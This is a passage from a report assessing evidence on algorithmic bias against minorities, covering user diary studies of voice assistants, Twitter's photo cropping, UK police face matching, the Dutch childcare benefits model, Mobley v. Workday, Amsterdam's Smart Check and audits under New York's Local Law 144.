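There is surprisingly little evidence on how well hiring more varied teams, the usual remedy, keeps designers from building for themselves. A woman founded the Digital City, and its planning group had four women and about fifteen men, but Rommes and colleagues found that this mix led to no extra attention to women users. The founder wasn't especially interested in women's issues, men did most of the programming, and everyone involved was already fascinated by the technology. One project with so few women can't settle whether varied teams help, but it shows that designers can be the same sex as users without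 sharing much else that matters for the design.

Holstein and colleagues judge diverse recruitment "helpful yet insufficient" for products sold worldwide, because no team can include every culture. This is a sensible inference from interviews, but none of the practitioner studies here compared the products of diverse and uniform teams. A researcher could do so by giving twenty teams of each kind the same brief, counting the user groups each team decides to test for, and measuring each product's errors by group.

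Participatory design gives future users a share in design decisions. Advocates of design justice recommend it, as do Sambasivan and colleagues for India. Practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' workshops also wanted to hear from people with direct experience, such as speakers of neglected dialects, but their companies mostly involved customers and users, often just for feedback on an existing product.

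Researchers have started to study a more modest form of involvement, in which users examine a product for harmful behaviour and report what they find. In *WeAudit* (2025), researchers showed such reports to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI, and asked how useful the reports were and how they might use them. The practitioners' answers can show whether developers would welcome users' help. Researchers would have to measure a product's errors before and after to find out whether that help makes it work better for a minority.

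Critics object that consultation can be token. The company with the essay scorer might invite five second-language students to a workshop after it has chosen the target, bought the data and announced a release date. The company could mention the students in its advertising, and they could improve the wording of the feedback screen, but they could no longer question whether teachers' marks are the right thing to predict. Sambasivan and colleagues similarly think that fairness work that ignores local conditions can be tokenism at best and harmful at worst.

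The students would have more influence if they joined before the company chose the target and if they could delay the release. Even then, five people can't represent everyone who learned English as a second language. A student who grew up speaking Spanish and one who grew up speaking Vietnamese may make different mistakes and want different things from the program. The company would still have to test it on many more students' essays, which would require asking those students what language they speak at home.

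## What minority users report

A company that wants to know how well its product works for people who speak a dialect can ask them, but they know only part of the answer. A woman whose voice assistant keeps mishearing her knows how often it fails, what she was trying to do and how she worked around the problem, but not how often it mishears other people.

### Talking so that the machine understands

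Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Participants described their use of the technology as it happened, filmed short videos and re-enacted a bad experience on camera. All but two (93 percent) had changed the way they spoke to get better results, such as by speaking more clearly or avoiding slang. One young woman from Texas had noticed that she got different results when she dropped her dialect. In effect, she had tested the technology from the outside by changing only her speech.

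The 93 percent figure covers only Black users who had already experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the cause, because the study required both. The study also had no comparison group, and many white users probably slow down for a machine too. Koenecke's measurements make it likely that Black speakers have to do so more often, but the diaries can't show how much more.

Most participants blamed the technology for its errors, while five (17 percent) blamed themselves for misspeaking or talking too fast. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, and nine disagreed. So about a third rejected the racial explanation, even though participants were chosen because they suspected that their speech was the problem. These answers do not fully support the suggestion in the paper's discussion that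 African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system.

Self-blame was more common among older people who were new to the technology. For *It’s Kind of Like Code-Switching* (2022), Harrington, Garg and colleagues worked with 30 Black adults aged 50 or over from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit, more than half of whom had never used a smart speaker. Participants wrote down health questions for five days, gave interviews, and then asked a Google Home speaker questions while a researcher watched. When the speaker didn't understand, many blamed their own technological skills.

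Several participants compared the experience to code-switching, which means changing one's speech and manner to suit the people around them, and which many Black Americans practise at work. "We do it all the time," one said. Another would have had to write the questions down before asking them, which removes the main attraction of a device that people can talk to. Some participants gave up on a question and asked about something else.

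It is harder to say how much of this had to do with race. All but two participants struggled with the phrase that wakes the device, and earlier studies had found the same difficulty among older people generally. The device also cut people off. When one participant said, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?", it registered only the first half and answered with general facts about glucose intolerance. Anyone who speaks slowly could have had the same problem. Harrington and colleagues conclude that cultural background mattered more than age, but they rely on the participants' own accounts, and the study had no white or younger comparison group.

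The interviews are better evidence of needs that a benchmark would miss. For instance, participants wanted to know what blood pressure or blood sugar was healthy for a Black woman their age, because they believed the usual ranges might not apply to them. The speaker often replied that it didn't understand. A test that counts wrong words in a fixed set of recordings would not include that question, and transcribing it perfectly would not have answered it.

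### Failures that leave no trace

When users adapt, the company's records look better than the product is. Suppose dialect speakers have 1,000 questions for a voice assistant that would mishear 24 percent of them in ordinary speech. Expecting trouble, they type 200 of the questions instead. They ask the other 800 in a more standard accent, and the assistant mishears 64 of those, or 8 percent. If its error rate for everyone else is 4 percent, a company that compared the groups would find a gap of 4 points instead of 20, and would find no record at all of the 200 typed questions. (The numbers are invented.)

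A user who adapts her speech to the product, rather than giving up on it, stays in the data and counts as a satisfied customer. If the company trains its next version on her recordings, it will have many examples of her telephone voice and few of the way she talks at home.

Logs can preserve some evidence of recognition failures. A person who repeats a question leaves two entries, and Mengesha and colleagues cite a finding that speakers lengthen their vowels after a recognition error. A developer could search for repeated questions and slower speech, then check whether they cluster among certain speakers. But this works only for people who adapt after a failure. Some of Harrington's participants assumed, before ever using the device, that they would need to speak something closer to standard English, so a log of their questions would contain no sample of their ordinary speech.

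Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the diary study's data are confidential and belong to Google. The company also employed two of the study's five researchers.

### Users who compare notes

A user who can't tell whether a fault affects only her can ask other people to try the same thing. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how 23 people do it. Participants first searched Google Images for signs of harmful bias while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary for 14 days and finally met in groups to discuss some of the cases.

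Participants submitted 160 reports, each with some evidence, on topics including race, sexual orientation, disability, body type and religion. The study paid each person $5 per report for up to six reports, so at least 22 of the 160 were unpaid. Because the researchers asked people to look for harm and defined it broadly, the total doesn't measure how common harm is. The reports do show that people without technical training can quickly find a wide range of possible harms.

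Participants' experience of bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted what they found. This is the method's main advantage, because a Dalit user may think of a search that would never occur to an engineer in California. It also means that a group with no participants will probably get little attention, which is why DeVos and colleagues recruited people from marginalised groups first.

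Lay users can also test a system more methodically if they have the right tools. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes IndieLabel, a web tool that let ordinary people examine Perspective API, which many websites use to score how toxic a comment is. These users found the problems that experts had already identified and some that nobody had flagged before.

Most public cases are much less orderly. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets about four products that users had accused of bias. They sorted 1,800 by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. Some tweets offered a hypothesis or evidence, and others supplied context, but many only passed the news on or expressed anger. Li and colleagues think this last group was especially important in getting companies and authorities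 to respond.

At least three of the four cases led to some kind of change. The researchers chose cases that had already attracted a lot of attention, so this result doesn't show how often complaints succeed in general.

### Twitter's photo previews

Twitter's photo-cropping program is unusually well documented among the four cases because users, the company and independent researchers all tested it. From 2018, the program cropped photographs for previews using a machine-learning model trained on records of people's eye movements to predict which part of a picture they would look at first. The model scored each point in a grid, and the program cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point.

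In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter and noticed that the preview showed his own face even after he swapped their positions. A programmer, Tony Arcieri, then posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When people suggested that McConnell's red tie was responsible, Arcieri changed its colour and got the same result, but inverting the colours of the whole image changed which face appeared, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020). Within days, people had shared the original post more than 76,000 times.

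These were sensible experiments, but repeating them with the same two politicians tests only those two faces. The posts that spread were also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 1,000 people each try one pair of faces on a program that picks the white face 54 percent of the time. If half of the 540 who see the white face chosen post their result, and only a tenth of the other 460 do, readers will see 270 posts in which the program chose the white face and 46 in which it chose the Black one. The program will appear to prefer white faces 85 percent of the time.

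Twitter at first replied that its testing before launch had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). The company described the test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) and conceded that it should have published the method at the time. For each pair of groups, it ran 200 trials in which it joined a face from each group into one image and recorded which face got the top score.

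Two hundred trials were too few to be reassuring, because chance alone can move the result by about seven points either way. A program that chose white faces 54 percent of the time would have passed the test about four times in five.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test for the company, using photographs of celebrities and running 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. Twitter published the main results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column below shows the less favoured group's share divided by the other group's, as in an impact ratio.

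| Comparison | Favoured group chosen | Other group chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White over Black | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Women over men | 58% | 42% | 0.72 |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0.57 |

Users were therefore right that the program favoured white faces, and Twitter's first answer was wrong. But users had overstated how strongly it did so, at least for ordinary photographs. Some had also complained that it preferred men to women, but in the test it preferred women. As in the hiring records, the racial gap among women was larger than the pooled figure.

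The reason for the preference is less clear. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responds to contrast, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. The model had also favoured Black people in one user's experiment with faces on a white background. The researchers call the contrast explanation speculative and add that it wouldn't excuse the result.

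The users' claims about the step that followed the scoring are better supported. In pictures of several people, the scores were often nearly equal, but the program always cropped around the highest-scoring person. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.49, every preview of that picture showed the first and left out the second, however many people posted it.

*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent study by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found a much stronger preference. The researchers used standardised portraits and copied the tall format of the Obama picture. Twitter's program chose the white woman over the Black woman in 409 of 500 images, or 82 percent, and the white man over the Black man in 294 of 500. But they warn that changing the shape, lighting or background could radically alter such figures, and that anyone could exploit this to get the result they wanted. So neither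 57 nor 82 percent is the true rate for Twitter, which can't be calculated without knowing which pictures people actually posted.

Users had also complained that previews of women showed their chests or legs instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each sex and found that about three in 100 crops missed the head for both sexes, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues looked at 336 pictures of the kind that had prompted the complaints, full-length photographs of women on a red carpet in front of sponsors' logos. The program cropped 138 of them (41 percent) to the body.

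The two findings are compatible. The model often seems to have picked out a logo or an accessory, which put the crop on the woman's body. Users were right about what they saw, but neither study supports the theory that the model had learned to select women's bodies. Prabhu and colleagues included no men in this part of their study, so it can't show whether crops would have landed on men's bodies less often in front of the same logos. Yee and colleagues accept that such a crop can demean a woman whatever caused it, since people who see the preview don't know how the model chose it.

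This was part of their case for abandoning automatic cropping instead of adjusting it. A program that chose Black and white faces equally often would still be deciding, without understanding the context, who in a picture mattered. In May 2021, about eight months after Madland's post, Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full to all users, and concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people".

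Outsiders could have pointed out the weakness of the 200-trial test if Twitter had published it in 2018. Once Twitter released its code, Prabhu and colleagues could use it to challenge the company's findings.

Few products are so easy for users to check. Anyone could upload two faces to Twitter, see the result at once, and show it to millions of people there. A borrower who is refused a loan has no similar way to compare her refusal with other borrowers'.

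### Who gets asked

Diaries and tweets come from people who volunteered or were angry enough to post. An opinion survey can reach a more representative sample, but it measures what people believe about AI, not how well AI products work for them. Most respondents have never watched a designer at work, so when a survey asks whether designers take account of people like them, their answers mainly reflect how much they trust the industry. Distrust still matters, because it may keep people away from a useful product.

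In a small survey reported in *FATE in AI*, Inuwa-Dutse (2023) asked 43 volunteers in Nigeria to rate the explanations that Facebook, Twitter and Instagram give for showing an advertisement, and also held a session on bias with 30 people. The Nigerian sample is a welcome departure from American ones. But 72 percent of the 43 were men and more than three quarters had a degree, so they are hardly representative of the Nigerians whom AI products serve worst. The paper correctly concludes that AI models can encode bias and amplify stereotypes, but people's ratings of explanations can't establish this.

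Researchers seem to have very rarely asked religious minorities about their experience of AI products. Religion was among the subjects of the reports to DeVos and colleagues, and in Harrington's study the speaker couldn't help a participant who asked it to recite the "Our Father". That request suggests that religious needs come up when users choose the questions, though it isn't evidence about a minority, since the prayer is Christian and the country is mostly Christian. A diary study of Muslim, Sikh or Jewish users would probably be an inexpensive way to learn what the existing tests leave out.

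People who have stopped using a product are missing from nearly all of this work. Mengesha and colleagues admitted only people who used voice technology at least a few times a month, which excluded anyone who had given it up. Harrington and colleagues came closer by recruiting beginners, and they suspect that the effort of code-switching will put many people off in the long run, but they didn't follow participants to find out. They also had to move many sessions online during the pandemic, and four people dropped out because of poor internet connections or ill health. A company could reach some of the missing users by asking people who return a device or close an account how they speak as well as why they left.

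## Inquiries, lawsuits and disclosed failures

People whose photographs turn up in a police face search usually never learn about it, so they couldn't report it in a diary study. Outsiders have learned about such systems mainly from inquiries, lawsuits, and documents that officials published or journalists obtained. These sources can also show who knew about a failure and for how long, which an outside test can't.

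### Face matching in Britain's police database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. Software from the German company Cognitec gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. An operator and then an investigating officer look at the results. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory.

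Most of the dates below come from Jones's *Police* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, and from police documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than for men, and uneven performance across racial groups |
| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office draft findings of possible bias |
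| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias; they order a stricter threshold, then reverse it the following month |
| October 2024 | Ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

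The ICO therefore found out roughly 20 months after the Home Office did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The chiefs acknowledge in their documents that the stricter threshold greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were losing leads, because the share of searches yielding a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. The published documents don't show how many of the lost matches had pointed to the right person, so it is unclear whether the lost leads outweighed the reduction in bias.

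In the laboratory's tests, the software found 91.9 percent of the people who were in the database even at a threshold of 0.9, the strictest reported. If real searches went as well, a rough estimate is that at most about 80 of the 420 would have lost a correct match, and the rest would have lost only wrong ones. But police often search with blurred CCTV stills, on which correct matches also score lower, so the true number was probably higher. Following up a sample of the lost matches would give a much better estimate.

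### What the false positive rates measure

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of a different company's software. The volunteers came mostly from agencies for actors and extras. Researchers searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In about half the searches, the database contained no picture of the volunteer, so any match was a false positive. The false positive rates below are shares of those searches.

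| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white people | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| False positives, Asian people | 0% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| False positives, Black people | 0% | 5.5% | 23.7% |
| False positives, Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| False positives, Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| False positives, everyone | 0% | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| People in the database correctly found | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

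Newspapers quoted the rates for 0.8. The pooled rate of 2.7 percent does not show the racial gap, and even the rate for Black people obscures a very large difference between women and men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Wilding and Boffey reported that wrong matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio is even less certain, and could be far off, because the rate for white women is so close to zero. But the racial gap is much too large to be due to chance.

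The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the ministry's summary suggests it was about 0.8 or lower. The summary puts the share of people correctly found at over 99 percent "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's test, the software reached that share at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, but found only 97.4 percent at 0.85. If police were using 0.75, more than a third of searches for Black women who weren't in the test database would have returned somebody else. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

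A wrong match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, and that person is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. The laboratory reweighted its searches to match the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black and Asian people made up 17.5 percent of the arrests it counted, but about 56 percent of the top-ranked wrong matches at a threshold of 0.7. This is not an estimate for real searches, because the test database held a far higher proportion of Black and Asian faces than police records are likely to hold.

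### The reply, the replacement and an arrest

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously, that trained officers review every match, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. The police reissued their guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

The Home Office described the new algorithm as one that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This assurance is weaker than it seems, because the laboratory also found no statistically significant variation in the old algorithm's false positives at a setting of 0.85. The police gave up that fairer setting because it produced fewer leads. The new algorithm will therefore help only if they accept a fair setting this time, or if it finds more of the right people at such a setting.

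The replacement, an algorithm from the company Idemia, is meant to run in a new national facial matching service. Operational tests were due in early 2026, but in February the ministry said the system was still under development. In November the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Police therefore seem to have kept using biased software for most of the year after the Home Office published the results.

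Police were also running more searches of this kind. They ran 252,798 in England and Wales in 2024, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article about the inspection, gives 291,341 for UK police in the year to March 2026, with 74 percent returning at least one possible match. That share is hard to reconcile with the stricter threshold if the inspectors counted matches the way the chiefs did.

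In November 2025 the police chiefs' records contained no wrongful arrests from database searches. The local officials who oversee police forces, however, wrote that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", in a statement quoted in Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. On 8 January 2026, the day Jones assured Parliament that manual safeguards had always been in place, police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited.

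Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, spent nearly ten hours in custody. The suspect in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law.

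One wrong match can't prove bias, because the software sometimes mistakes one white man for another too. Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that the arrest was unlawful, because officers had compared the pictures themselves. That defence is awkward for the Home Office, whose main assurance was that officers would catch the software's mistakes. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases.

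Secrecy did more to prolong this failure than Burrell's other forms of opacity. A few officials knew the error rates, but the people in the photographs, the regulator and Parliament did not. Lack of technical skill was also a problem, as some investigators misunderstood what a match meant. Complexity may explain why nobody has said what makes the software confuse Black women's faces, but it didn't stop the laboratory from measuring the errors.

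Oversight has begun to tighten. The ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a statute and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body would have made a difference in 2024 only if the ministry had been required to send it the draft findings.

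### Nationality in the Dutch benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest risk scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority investigated the system and found in July 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

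An input like this can appear to justify itself. Suppose 5 percent of applications contain an error, whether or not the applicant is Dutch, and the office has checked 10 percent of the foreigners' applications but only 2 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 applications from each group, it will have found 50 errors among the foreigners and 10 among the Dutch. A model that treats every unchecked application as correct will learn that foreigners are five times as risky, and will send officials to check even more of them. (The numbers are invented, and the Dutch model may have gone wrong in another way.)

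Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application got no information about why the model had selected it. When some of the parents asked for their files, the authority sent pages it had almost entirely blacked out.

In 2014 a fraud team in a different part of the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. Many of them had a second nationality. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and Parliament did not see her memo until 2020. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the families in August 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years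 uncovering the details.

The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, some of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

The model accounts for only part of this. The fraud team itself chose the Eindhoven agency, and the ruinous demands came from a reading of the law under which a small error could cost a family the whole allowance. The model helped decide whose applications officials examined, and a family whose application nobody examined was in much less danger from the harsh rule.

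Secrecy was again the main form of opacity. The model's complexity may have made individual scores hard to explain, but the data protection authority only needed to see the list of inputs, which it had the legal power to demand.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, whose hundred-odd rejections are described at the start of this report, has no such power, so he has to persuade a court to order disclosure. He first sued in February 2023. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression, and his CV lists Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that Workday's software can detect race from details like this, and that its personality tests can disadvantage people with mental health conditions. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person had read the application.

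Mobley's first obstacle was that employment law mostly binds employers, and he had not applied for a job at Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. On 12 July 2024 she ruled on the amended complaint, settling less than some press summaries implied. She rejected the theory that Workday is an "employment agency", because screening people who have already applied is different from finding workers for an employer. But she accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated the traditional job of rejecting applicants to its software.

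Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because the complaint lacked facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. At this stage a judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore decided that Workday *could* be an agent if Mobley proves his allegations, and did not rule on whether its software discriminates.

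In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday stated that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July she extended the group to people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought. These orders cover only age, so they don't yet give Black applicants a collective claim.

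Disclosure could help Mobley more than further job applications would. His lawyers can ask for the scores, the inputs, the company's own bias tests, and a list of which employers switched on which features. If they also had applicants' ages, they could calculate selection rates by age. Rates by race will be harder to calculate, because employers hold much of that data and many applicants never give it. The lawyers would also need results for each job, since the hiring records from pymetrics looked acceptable when pooled.

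The public may see little of this because companies usually get a court order that keeps commercially sensitive documents confidential, and many cases settle before trial. A settlement might compensate the applicants without informing anyone else.

So far, the opacity Mobley faces is nearly all secrecy. If the court orders Workday to hand over its models, he will need experts to read them because of Burrell's second form of opacity, the specialist skill needed to understand code. Her third form, the difficulty even experts have in interpreting some models, may also matter depending on the kind of models Workday uses, but it may not matter much for a disparate-impact claim.

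### Amsterdam tests first

By contrast, the people who built Amsterdam's Smart Check looked for bias before relying on the system. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, describes the project. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, which caseworkers did by judgement. With the benefits scandal still fresh in mind, it set out to do this fairly.

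The team chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on past investigations, using 15 characteristics of each applicant but leaving out nationality, sex and age. When the team tested the model by group, it still wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The team adjusted the weight of the training examples until the gap largely disappeared.

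The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023 and found bias again, this time in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. It also failed to outperform the caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

Old data can't fully represent new applicants. The training records covered people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who may have differed from the people who applied in 2023. If the city had stopped after the first round of tests, it would have reported that it had found and removed the bias, even though the model treated women worse.

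Hardly any of the opacity Burrell describes was present. The model was readable, the team had the skills to read it, and the city let outsiders examine the results. That openness didn't prevent the bias, but it kept the failure from lasting long. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and better statistics couldn't have answered that objection.

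Abandoning Smart Check doesn't make Amsterdam's older procedure fair, because caseworkers still decide whom to investigate and they may be biased too. The city knows more about the faults of the model it abandoned than most cities know about their staff's judgement.

### What incident databases collect

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. In *AI for All* (2024), Shams, Zowghi and Bano examined incidents from two of these lists, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and found that almost half concerned diversity and inclusion. Among those, discrimination by race, gender and age was the most common problem.

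This is useful evidence of what kinds of harm have come to light, but an entry usually begins with a news story, so it doesn't show that half of all AI failures involve discrimination or that religion and caste seldom matter. The AI Incident Database's record of the British face-matching problem reproduces The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), which appeared more than a year and a half after the Home Office learned of the draft findings. The entry for Choudhury's arrest, OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK* (2026), is dated 25 February, seven weeks after police came to his door.

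Choudhury learned only after filing a complaint about his arrest that software had picked him out. An officer then saw no need to raise the case as part of "wider organisational learning", telling him that a review of the technology was already under way. If Choudhury had not complained, the police chiefs' count of wrongful arrests might still be zero. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that police don't log their use of these searches, so people may become suspects without realising why.

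News coverage can heavily skew which failures are recorded. Suppose 200 systems treat a minority badly. In 100 of them the harm is dramatic, such as an arrest, and there is a 30 percent chance that a journalist hears of it. In the other 100 the harm is a slightly lower score or a worse answer, and the chance is 1 percent. A database built from news reports would then contain about 30 dramatic cases and one quiet one. Quiet failures would make up about 3 percent of the database, although they are half of all the failures.

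The four cases here became public under similar conditions. Each involved a public body or a large company, in a country with a working press and courts, and at least one person who was stubborn or had legal powers. The cases are good evidence of how a failure can last and who could have ended it sooner. They can't show how common such failures are, because nobody has counted the systems that failed unnoticed, or those that passed an honest test and so never made the news.

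## Evaluations of laws and documents meant to reveal bias

Laws that make companies test their software by demographic group and publish the results could reveal failures that never reach the news. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first to require this of commercial software. It bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since checked how much it revealed.

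### What New York requires

The employer first decides whether the law covers its software. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. The law applies only if the employer also relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight and the interview and references 30 percent each is therefore covered, but would not be if it weighted all three equally.

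An employer with a covered tool needs a new audit every year. The auditor normally works from records of past applicants and computes a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic groups, and each combination of sex and group. The employer then posts a summary on its website that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

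If the software scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading when the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants score above the median, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 are white and 4 are Black, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

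The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that employers don't have to do anything about a bad result, but that other laws against discrimination still apply.

The law takes its categories from a form on which employers report their workforce to the federal government, so it covers only sex and race or ethnicity and omits categories such as religion, age and disability. A tool could reject every Muslim applicant and the audit could still show no bias. An auditor would also count Dalit and Brahmin applicants together as Asian.

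### Groups below 2 percent

Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. They must justify the omission and still report the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

The city's own sample audit shows the effect. It covers 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Seventeen are Native American women, and the tool selected seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one in the sample below 0.8, and the rule would let the auditor omit it. There is a decent reason to allow the omission, since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

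A percentage is the wrong way to decide whether a group is too small to judge, and a minimum number of people would make more sense. In an audit of a million applications, 2 percent is 20,000 people, far more than the few hundred that a reasonable test needs. Yet in another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to report a ratio for four Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4 percent. Under the present rule, the smallest minorities can be left out of the ratios however much data accumulates about them.

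### How few employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

A missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use the kind of software the law covers, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check these answers, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to the software's score. Wright and colleagues call this "null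 compliance", meaning that a missing audit isn't evidence of either compliance or violation.

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, employers had omitted about 20 percent of ratios under the 2 percent rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

Selective publication may explain part of this. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. These are recollections rather than a count, but clients have a clear incentive to withhold bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a lawsuit that costs far more.

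### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list of audits and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

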